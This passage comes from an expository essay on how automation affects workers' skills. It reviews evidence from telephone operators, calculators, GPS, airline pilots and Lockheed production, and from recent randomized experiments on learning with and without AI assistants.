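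Real taxi earnings are harder to interpret, because ride-hailing apps arrived at about the same time as cheap navigation. The apps matched drivers with passengers, set the price, and in many cities avoided the limits on taxi licences. A driver whose income fell after 2010 may have lost more because of these changes than because of cheap navigation.

Telephone operators provide better evidence. In the early 1900s, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. Because the change happened city by city, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare cities that had switched with similar cities that hadn't yet.

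Feigenbaum and Gross used linked census records to follow telephone operators who were working when automatic switches arrived. Ten years later, these operators were more likely than comparable women to be in a lower-paying occupation or no longer working. The next generation of young women did much better. Most of the operators' jobs had gone, but young women were as likely to be employed as before, because more of them found secretarial or restaurant work. Working girls aged 16 to 18 were still more likely to be in lower-paying jobs after the switches arrived, though those aged 19 to 22 earned about the same.

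Nobody seems to have suffered because later generations couldn't run a switchboard. The losses fell on operators who had already put years into the job, and would have looked much smaller to anyone who counted only whether young women could find work. Younger women avoided these losses because other employers were expanding, and they could find work as typists and waitresses. In a stagnant economy, the same automation might have hurt both generations.

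### Was work deskilled overall?

Braverman believed that management was stripping skill out of work in general. Autor and Thompson's figures are a partial test of that claim and don't support it for the period after 1980. When the tasks that occupations gained and lost are counted together, average expertise rose, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations in 38 years, which is worth around half a percent of pay by the wage estimate above. Expertise rose in ten of the twelve broad occupational groups. It fell in farming and mining, and in cleaning and protective services, which needed little of it to begin with. The largest rise, about 0.12 standard deviations, was in clerical and administrative work, which Braverman had expected to become more like factory work.

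The near-zero average is a poor summary because it combines jobs like the accounting clerk's with jobs like the inventory clerk's. Braverman's account describes the inventory clerks quite well, but if these figures are right, he was wrong to assume that automation would affect most workers in the same way.

The figures start just after Braverman's book came out, so they can't show whether he was right about the decades he studied. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, go further back by using the text of job advertisements from 1960 to 2000. They found that routine tasks declined at least as much because the work within occupations changed as because people moved to other occupations. Testing Braverman by counting job titles would therefore miss at least half of the change, because it treats a machinist in 1960 as equivalent to a machinist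 in 2000. But a decline in routine tasks isn't necessarily a gain in skill, as the example of the inventory clerks shows.

Braverman complained that people keep lowering the standard for calling work "skilled". This objection is less of a problem for Autor and Thompson, who score jobs in 1977 and 2018 with the same list of words. But their list favours knowledge with a technical vocabulary. The Boston bakers who judged bread by its smell were doing expert work that anyone could describe in everyday words. If a later description of their job mentioned "programmable thermostatic controls", the job might score higher even though it no longer required the bakers' skill. Counting rare words also can't measure the loss that mattered most to Braverman, the worker's control over how to do the job.

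### How fast skills lose value, and how fast people lose skills

Wage records can show how quickly employers stop paying for what people know. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared the skills employers listed in more than 22 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill old if it was common in 2007 but had disappeared or become at most a fifth as frequent by 2019, and new if it was common in 2019 but had been absent or at most a twentieth as frequent in 2007.

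About 29% of job advertisements in 2019 asked for at least one skill that the same employer had not asked for in the same occupation in 2007. The share was 47% in computing and mathematical jobs and under 20% in fields such as teaching and law. About 16% of the computing and mathematical advertisements in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once the standard software for animation on websites.

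In their model, a worker's pay in year $t$ of a career is

$$w\,\big[H + (t-1)a\big]\,(1-\Delta)^{t-1},$$

where $w$ is what the career pays per unit of skill, $H$ is what the worker learned at school, $a$ is how much they learn each year, and $\Delta$ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose $H$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.1, so that after ten years the worker has learned as much on the job as at school. If 2% of the tasks change each year, pay has risen by 63%. If 5% change, it has risen by only 20%. A fast-changing career that started out paying 30% more would by then pay slightly less.

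Deming and Noray found a milder version of this pattern among American graduates. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers, but 33% more at age 50. The decline was associated with the job rather than the degree. People who worked in computing or engineering without a degree in either started with an advantage of nearly 40%, which halved within a decade, while the advantage of computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields grew. These comparisons are mostly between younger and older people in the same years, so some of the difference may come from what each generation studied.

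These workers' skills could become obsolete even if they forgot nothing, and obsolescence doesn't always reduce a person's income. Deming and Noray cite research by Horton and Tambe, which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed when Apple stopped supporting Flash, but the programmers' wages held up because they quickly learned other skills.

Skill loss is harder to measure. People who have been out of work tend to do worse when they return, but less capable people are also more likely to be out of work. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) avoids this problem by studying Greece, where education graduates used to be entitled to a teaching post but had to wait for one. Their place in the queue depended on the exact day they received their degree, which depended on things like when a professor entered a grade. Among people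 who graduated in the same month, the length of the wait therefore had little to do with how good a teacher they would be.

Each extra year a teacher spent without formal employment lowered their future students' national exam scores by about 0.05 standard deviations and made those students 1.8 percentage points less likely to get into university. Part of this effect comes from experience the teacher never gained. Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers who had equal experience but had waited different lengths of time for formal employment, and estimated that skill itself fades by 4.3% a year among inexperienced teachers. The curriculum and classroom technology stayed the same, so obsolescence can't explain the decline.

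At that rate, a teacher would lose about a fifth of their skill in five years. Dinerstein and colleagues also estimate a much higher rate of 17.2% a year, which would mean a loss of about 60% over five years. This estimate is less precise and comes mainly from more experienced teachers in a small sample of schools. Other economists' estimates, for other kinds of work and with other methods, range from 6–8% a year to 31% for white-collar workers who change industry.

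These figures give some idea of whether the models of AI use are realistic. In the worked example based on the Augmentation Trap, a worker who hands the whole job to AI loses about 26% of their skill in the first year. That is six times the 4.3% rate for inexperienced Greek teachers and one and a half times the higher estimate. If workers forget as slowly as 4.3% a year, a long-run fall in output is much less likely than the example suggests. But teaching may be an unusually durable skill, and some of the teachers probably kept in practice by giving private lessons while they waited.

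*Time out of work and skill depreciation* (Edin and Gustavsson, 2005) measured ability directly, using the results of 622 people in Sweden who took a literacy test in 1994 and again in 1998. The questions were practical, such as how to follow the instructions on a medicine label or adjust a bicycle. A full year out of work was associated with a fall of about five percentiles, for example from the 50th to the 45th. This is notable because people also read at home. But the data show time out of work only for people who were out of work at the second test, about 12% of the sample. Anyone who lost a job and found another between the tests counts as having worked throughout. Time out of work was also not assigned at random. Illness, for instance, could have both put someone out of work and lowered their score.

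Even the Greek result doesn't apply directly to automation, because a teacher on a waiting list stops doing the whole job, while a clerk with a computer stops doing only part of it and may practise the rest more than before. Losing practice in one task could do less damage than a year without teaching, or it could do as much damage but to a narrower skill.

### The first evidence on AI

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 examined whether AI takes the easier or the harder part of people's jobs. It matched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to tasks in a US government database and estimated how much education each task requires. People tended to use Claude for the tasks that need more schooling. If those tasks disappeared, the remaining work would on average require less education, a change known as deskilling. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan complicated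 trips but would still handle ticketing and payments. The opposite would happen to property managers, who would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations.

By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, travel agents could then expect lower pay and more competition for their jobs. But Anthropic's estimate is a first approximation, which assumes that AI completely takes over every task people now use it for and that the rest of the job stays the same. A travel agent who plans a trip with Claude's help may still be the one who notices that a connection is too tight. Years of education and rare words are also different measures of expertise, so a job could rise on one and fall on the other.

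*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, compared with less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations has not fallen in a similar way. The decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them, and it is much larger in the number of jobs than in pay.

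*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies instead of occupations. It identifies firms that adopted generative AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate it into the business. From 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to firms that hadn't adopted it, but senior employment did not. The difference came mainly from slower hiring rather than dismissals.

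Both results are what one would expect if AI now does the routine work that juniors used to do in exchange for training, but there are other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. When a firm wants to shrink without dismissing anyone, it stops recruiting, which mainly affects young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm and repeated the analysis without technology companies. These checks make a general slump at those companies a less convincing explanation, but they don't rule out every change that specifically affects young people in office jobs. Firms that recruit AI specialists are also unusual, and might have changed whom they hire anyway.

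Even if AI is the only reason a 23-year-old wasn't hired, a payroll record doesn't show whether that person learned the trade somewhere else or whether anyone will miss the skill in twenty years. For the clerks and telephone operators, too, we know quite well who gained and lost income, but almost nothing about what any of them could still do unaided. The Greek and Swedish studies did measure ability or its results, but those people's practice was interrupted by a waiting list or a spell out of work, not by a machine taking over their tasks.

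## Skills after calculators, satellite navigation and autopilots

Researchers have tested what people can still do without calculators, satellite navigation and autopilots, either by taking the tool away or by comparing heavy users with light ones. People have also used these tools long enough to know whether they miss the old skills.

### Calculators in the classroom

When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies comparing classes that used calculators with classes that didn't. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved them. The exception was Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils'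 basic skills.

The measured effect of calculators on pupils' skills depends on whether the test allows them. If it does, a higher score may only mean that the calculator gave correct answers. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000; journal version 2003) combined 53 studies. Pupils who had learned with calculators did better at calculation and problem-solving when they could use them in the test. When the test barred calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use didn't hinder pupils' skills overall.

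Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice* quotes a 2018 review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, which concluded that pupils "become better at arithmetic in general" if teachers combine calculators with mental and other methods. These pupils are also likely to use calculators less, and more sensibly. A child who guesses that 19 × 21 is about 400 before checking it on a calculator is practising estimation, unlike one who just types in the sum and copies down the answer. The charity's summary, *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that older pupils have them more often so that they learn to decide when to use one.

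All this is good evidence that calculators needn't stop children from learning arithmetic, but much weaker evidence about whether people lose the skill later, because the children were still having arithmetic lessons. An adult who last did long division thirty years ago has probably forgotten some of the steps, but could relearn them from a textbook in an evening or two and will almost never have to. That adult still needs a rough sense of how big an answer should be. Someone who means to divide 4,800 by 12, types an extra zero and gets 4,000 should notice that the answer is ten times too big.

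### Search engines and saved files

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published a paper in Science on what became known as the Google effect. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer, half believing it would save them and half believing it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than the statement itself. In a third, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after hard questions, as if the words had distracted them. This suggested that hard questions make people think of computers.

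In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues published a large project that repeated social science experiments from Science and Nature. It failed to reproduce the third result. The evidence for the saving effect is stronger. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remember saved information less well, provided they have reason to think the saving is reliable.

Even if the saving effect is real, it isn't skill loss. A person who doesn't memorise a fact because the computer has it may still be able to memorise another. To show that search engines weaken memory itself, researchers would have to find that heavy users also remember less when they know they can't look anything up. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test that.

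Relying on a record does harm when the record is missing or wrong. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, quotes the psychologist Lauren Richmond, who says that a shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home is worse off than if they had planned to remember everything. Frankel also describes a 2019 experiment in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. Forgetting a list means a second trip to the shop, but an altered record could do much more harm because the person relying on it has no reason to check it.

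### Satellite navigation

There is fairly good evidence that a driver can follow spoken directions across a city without learning the way. This is different from losing the ability to learn a route. In one experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, people walked six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or after a guide had shown them the way once. Those who used GPS were worse than the guided group at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route. They may still have been able to learn a route well without it.

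Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for the second kind of loss. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes whose paths led from a central platform towards a landscape of mountains, trees and pyramids. The drivers learned which paths contained an object. Some learned a rule such as "when I see the pyramids, go left", while others learned where the object was relative to the landmarks. The experimenters then paired the paths differently, so that such rules led to the wrong path and only people who knew the layout did well.

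Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use tended to rely less on the layout, notice fewer landmarks and draw poorer maps of a maze. The correlations were weak, at around −0.2, so GPS experience accounted for roughly 5% of the differences between drivers. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS use with eleven measures of navigation, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant.

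About three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, too few to settle much. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with correlations as strong as −0.68. People usually cite this result as proof that GPS damages spatial memory, but the −0.68 comes from the second of two trials in one maze. The correlation for the first trial was 0.05. For the two trials together it was −0.15, with a margin of error that runs from a strong negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

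Reverse causation is also a problem, since people who get lost easily have more reason to buy a GPS device. To rule this out, Dahmani and Bohbot asked the drivers to rate their own sense of direction, and concluded that GPS use had probably caused the decline because heavy users didn't rate themselves lower. But the ratings were a poor guide to ability. They had no relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse when the paths changed. A driver could have a poor memory for places, use GPS because of it, and still report a good sense of direction.

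Larger studies give less reason for alarm. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 822 Americans with a mobile game whose scores predict real-world wayfinding, and found no significant association between those scores and reliance on GPS. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues) pooled 18 studies and found that people who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings slightly less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). The correlation between GPS use and actual wayfinding was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.41.

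That last figure is weak evidence of how well GPS users would find their way without GPS, because in most of the wayfinding experiments they kept it during the test. In one exception, Iveta Fajnerová and colleagues tested people before and after they had used GPS glasses for about three hours a week over three months, and found no significant effect on wayfinding. Three months is a short time, though, and Miola and colleagues rated about 69% of the studies they reviewed as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

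Age may matter more than hours of GPS use. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that older people who relied on GPS for whole journeys rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. One possible explanation in the paper is that they had developed their ability before GPS became common. If so, the people to study are those who have never driven without GPS. The 50 drivers in Montreal were young, but most of them also grew up before every phone had a map.

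People who have lost navigation skills could probably regain some of them. *Virtual Reality-Based Orienteering Training Improves Spatial Memory in College Students* reports gains among students who had serious trouble finding their way, although GPS hadn't caused it. *Get the unbalance right* reviews research suggesting that navigation aids designed to help users form a mental map can improve navigation while preserving spatial knowledge.

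### Accountants without their software

Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system without AI for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, his team found in 2018 that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

This is a clearer case of skill loss than anything in the research on GPS, because the accountants' inability to do a routine task was observed directly rather than inferred from a correlation. The task is also closer to most people's work than navigating a virtual maze. But this is only one group of accountants, and forgetting may not explain all of their difficulty. Over ten years, some staff will have joined who never did the work by hand, and rules and forms will have changed, so even a perfect memory of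 the old procedure might not have been enough.

The accountants apparently discovered that they had lost the skill only when they no longer had the software. Until then, their accounts were as good as before, so a manager looking at the accounts would have seen no reason to arrange practice. The loss probably did only modest harm, because an accountant who has forgotten a procedure can look it up or ask a colleague elsewhere, and late accounts are expensive and inconvenient but not disastrous.

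### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots can't stop for long to look things up. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours each. In normal flight, an autopilot moves the controls, and a display called a flight director shows the control movements needed. A flight management computer follows the stored route and works out what comes next, and a warning system detects failed instruments. The researchers took these away in different combinations.

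The pilots' manual and visual skills were still good. Only two of the 16 ever practised with all the flying aids switched off, but on the arrival the group flew about as accurately by hand as with the autopilot, with no statistically significant difference. They were somewhat rusty, however. During the busy few minutes of abandoning a landing and climbing away, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

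The pilots did much worse on the mental side of the job. They next had to navigate with radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in training but no longer practised. All but one could tune the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 made none of these errors.

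The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong. But when an altimeter was faulty, five pilots never checked it against the working altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until they set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are close to losing lift. Half of them had the problem under control after one or two warnings, while the rest set off between four and 13.

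A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already found this division between manual and mental skills. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Well-learned control skills survived, but memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues point out that the recency rules for pilots reflect this difference. Pilots are allowed to fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but lose permission to fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

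The 747 pilots were supposed to follow what the computer did as it navigated. Every couple of minutes the researchers asked them what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that whether pilots keep their mental skills depends on whether they follow along with the automation. But the pilots whose minds wandered may never have been such good navigators. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots, and no comparison group that had flown old-fashioned aircraft all along. Still, an experienced captain who can't say where the aircraft is on the approach has almost certainly got worse at keeping track of its position.

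### Practice on purpose

In a January 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage their pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, warning that constant use of automated systems does not reinforce manual skills. This advice is sensible, but the 747 study suggests that it is only part of the remedy, because ordinary hand-flying mainly exercises the skills that last best. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but they usually kept the flight director on for guidance and let the computer handle the route. Casner and colleagues think practice with the flight director on probably isn't enough even to maintain the skill of scanning the instruments. They recommend more frequent practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults, perhaps on computer-based simulators.

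The type of practice matters as well as the amount. Pilots who said their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those failures rather than how to investigate an unfamiliar one.

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn celestial navigation once GPS could give a ship's position automatically, which left the Navy without a fallback. Celestial navigation is the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars with a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables. The academy started teaching it again in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signal. GPS was still reliable in ordinary use, but the Navy had come to think an attack on it was more likely, and in a war every ship in a region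 could lose the signal at the same time.

Reviving the skill took little effort. The method is fully written down and merchant navies had kept teaching it, so the academy didn't have to reconstruct it from retired officers' memories. Students got a few hours of basic lessons, which is enough to understand the method but hardly enough to use it quickly on a rolling deck.

An aircraft factory has a harder time keeping its knowledge, because much of it isn't written down. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist C. Lanier Benkard (2000) studied how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. Aircraft makers normally need fewer hours per plane as they build more. Lockheed's hours fell at first, but rose again after it cut production. Benkard estimated that the company kept only about 61% of its production experience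 from one year to the next.

In a simplified yearly version, experience $E$ changes according to

$$E_{t+1} = 0.61\,E_t + q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the number of planes built in the year. A factory that builds 39 planes a year ends up with a steady stock of 100 planes' worth of experience, because it forgets as much each year as it learns. If orders fall to 20 a year, the stock drifts down to about 51. By an old rule of thumb in the industry, the labour per plane falls by 20% each time experience doubles, so the factory would end up needing about 24% more labour for each plane.

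That is much faster forgetting than the 4.3% a year that Dinerstein and colleagues found among inexperienced Greek teachers, probably because a company loses knowledge whenever a worker leaves, even if the worker remembers everything. No machine took over the work at Lockheed, but the case shows that losing tacit knowledge can add to the cost of every unit produced, even without an emergency, and that a firm may have to pay for slow, clumsy production while its workers learn.

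### Which losses were acceptable

The table applies the cost comparison to these skills. The entries are rough judgements, since hardly anyone has measured these costs.

| Skill | When people still need it | Cost of lacking it | Time to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division by hand | Almost never | Trivial | Hours |
| Finding the way in a city | When a phone or signal fails | Lost time | Weeks or more, but passers-by can help |
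| Routine accounting by hand | When software fails or changes | Delay and errors | Days or weeks |
| Celestial navigation | When GPS is jammed at sea | Possibly a ship | Too long, if nobody aboard has learned it |
| Navigating and diagnosing faults in flight | When cockpit systems fail | Possibly everyone aboard | None |

If satellite navigation saves a driver five minutes a week, it saves a little over four hours a year. If the phone dies twice a year and the driver is lost for half an hour each time, the driver loses one hour but still comes out more than three hours ahead, despite being unable to find the way unaided. Carrying a charger could prevent most of that loss. USC Dornsife's *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating* is similarly relaxed about the lost skill, and its title ends "but that's OK".

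Inuit travellers have traditionally found their way by the wind, the shape of snowdrifts and the stars. Dahmani and Bohbot note that in parts of northern Canada the most direct GPS route is rarely the best, because it doesn't account for safety, and that relying heavily on the device can be life-threatening if it breaks. The old skill is therefore useful even while the device works, and a hunter can't relearn it during a storm if the device fails.

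When pilots lose skill, the harm also falls largely on other people. Passengers can't judge whether the pilot has kept in practice, and an airline saves money on every simulator session it doesn't schedule. The harm to others is the externality $E$ in the cost comparison, and it is a good reason for regulators to set minimum practice for pilots but not for drivers.

### How closely do these tools resemble AI?

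Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that generative AI is "the first technology that automates various cognitive faculties around thinking and interpretation". A driver with GPS still decides where to go, but a manager who asks a chatbot what the sales figures mean may be leaving all of the interpretation to it.

Cockpit automation is the best precedent for AI because it took over keeping track of the situation and noticing faults, as well as moving the controls. Pilots' skills in tracking the situation and noticing faults had suffered most. This suggests that people who let AI interpret things for them will probably lose more skill than people who let it type for them. But a pilot flying an approach follows a published chart, and each step has a right answer, so the task is much closer to remembering a procedure than to deciding whether a client should settle a lawsuit. Nobody can tell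 from pilots' experience how fast that kind of judgement fades, or whether it fades at all in someone who keeps making other decisions all day.

Calculators are a misleading precedent for generative AI in one respect. They almost never get a sum wrong, so nobody needs long division to check them. Generative AI still makes plausible mistakes, so anyone responsible for its work needs the underlying skill every day to check it. As AI becomes more reliable, this reason for keeping the skill gets weaker, and for some tasks it may disappear, as it did with calculators.

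Nearly all the evidence also comes from people who learned the skill before they got the tool, or who were being taught it at the time. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold if airlines cut basic training, because a skill lasts only if the pilot first learns it thoroughly. A trainee lawyer who has used AI since the first day at work is more like the Grade 4 pupils, whose basic skills did seem to suffer from steady calculator use, than like the pilots.

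AI also covers far more tasks than any of the older tools. A broken calculator doesn't stop its owner from writing a letter, but an office that uses a single AI service for its letters, code and accounts could lose help with all three at once. The philosopher Andy Clark told Frankel that people who extend their minds into online services make themselves vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

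But AI, unlike a calculator, can explain long division. It can also generate unlimited practice cases, which would lower $K$, the yearly burden of staying in practice. The pilots' experience suggests that easy practice isn't enough unless somebody requires it. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon and still had the equipment on board, but none said they ever used it to keep their skills sharp.

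## Experiments that take the AI away

Casner and colleagues showed that Boeing 747 pilots navigated badly without their computers, but could not say how well the same pilots would have navigated if they had never used them. Researchers who study AI can answer this kind of question by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without AI, then taking the AI away and giving everyone the same test. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, so a difference in scores that is too large to be luck must come from having had the AI.

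To measure AI's effect on learning, we have to compare the test scores of people who practiced with AI and people who practiced without it. Suppose the AI group solves 90% of the practice problems and then 60% of the test problems, where nobody has AI, while the other group solves 50% and then 60%. The AI group's score drops 30 points, but only because it no longer has the tool. If the other group had scored 75% on the test, the AI group would be 15 points behind, most likely because it had learned less during practice. These experiments therefore mostly measure how much people fail to learn, rather than how much skill they lose.

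Researchers often report the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so they can compare tests with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a student at the 50th percentile who gains 0.2 standard deviations moves to the 58th.

People are poor judges of how much they have learned, so asking them is no substitute for a test. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates who had studied a topic without AI how much using it would have raised their score on a test a week later. The students guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, but the measured effect was 3.9 points.

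### Practice scores and exam scores

Scores that people get with the tool are a poor guide too. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some without AI. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

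Pupils using the tutor scored highest in practice, followed by those using the chatbot and then those doing ordinary classwork. In the exam, the ordinary classwork group tied for first with the tutor group. Pupils using the tutor had more than doubled their practice scores but apparently learned no more maths than they would have without it, so their practice scores were even more misleading than the chatbot group's. The chatbot's harm was smaller than "17% lower" may suggest, because 17% is a share of a low average mark. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, which is about five marks out of a hundred.

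The same happens with younger beginners. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), in which 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions. During the training, those with an AI code generator did far better than those without, by 1.67 standard deviations. When both groups took a test without the generator immediately afterwards, they scored almost the same.

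Schools and colleges can no longer assume that unsupervised work is done without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online learning platform to compare questions that AI can easily answer with questions that it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students' odds of getting the first kind right, relative to the second, rose by 85% in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones. This wasn't an experiment, so some other change might have reduced what students learned, but it is hard to think of one that would also have improved their unsupervised results. A teacher who saw only those results would have thought that the students were learning more.

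### Learning less with AI

Programmers learn many of their tools by using them on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly wrote code in Python and gave them two tasks that required Trio, a library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

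The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But the few who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for people without AI.

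The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The median person without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to understand it better to fix them. If that explains the gap, it matters for people who supervise AI, because finding errors is the skill they most need when checking its code.

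*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three much larger trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Half the participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that already had the solutions, and the other half worked without it. Everyone then did three more problems without the chatbot.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved unaided, never had AI |
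|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first trial has a serious flaw. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check by asking it for the answers. The analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other group. This removed many of the weakest people from the group without AI, while equally weak people remained in the AI group. If everyone who was dropped would have solved none of the test problems, the two groups' averages would have been almost identical, at about 55%. That is the most extreme case, and the real effect of the flaw was probably smaller, but it still makes the 17-point gap unreliable.

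Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second trial. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none, which removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the other group. People without AI also got a side panel showing worked solutions they had already seen. The panel disappeared before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap shrank to six points but was still larger than chance would easily explain. It also remained among people who had solved all three easy problems. The reading trial used a similar check with only one question and found a gap of 13 points.

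Two features of the fraction trials make even the six points hard to interpret. One of the three test problems had already appeared in the practice set with the same numbers, so people who had worked it out themselves may have remembered the answer rather than been better at fractions. Participants could also skip problems, and they earned the same whether they tried or not. In the first trial, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% for the others. Liu and colleagues see this as a loss of persistence. They may be right, but people who had just lost an AI that did the work in seconds may not have wanted to do fractions for no extra pay. In the second trial, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

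All these people took the test within minutes. André Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. Aysa Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that the harm can last, though it comes from one modest-sized trial.

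A better-known study provides weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp (EEG) while people wrote essays with and without a chatbot. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. A brain recording also can't replace a test of skill. People probably think less while a chatbot writes their essay, but that doesn't show how well they can write without it later.

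### Learning as much, or more

In other experiments, people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and to write an essay about it. Half of them could use any AI they liked. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the AI group's lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and they also wrote slightly better essays without using AI.

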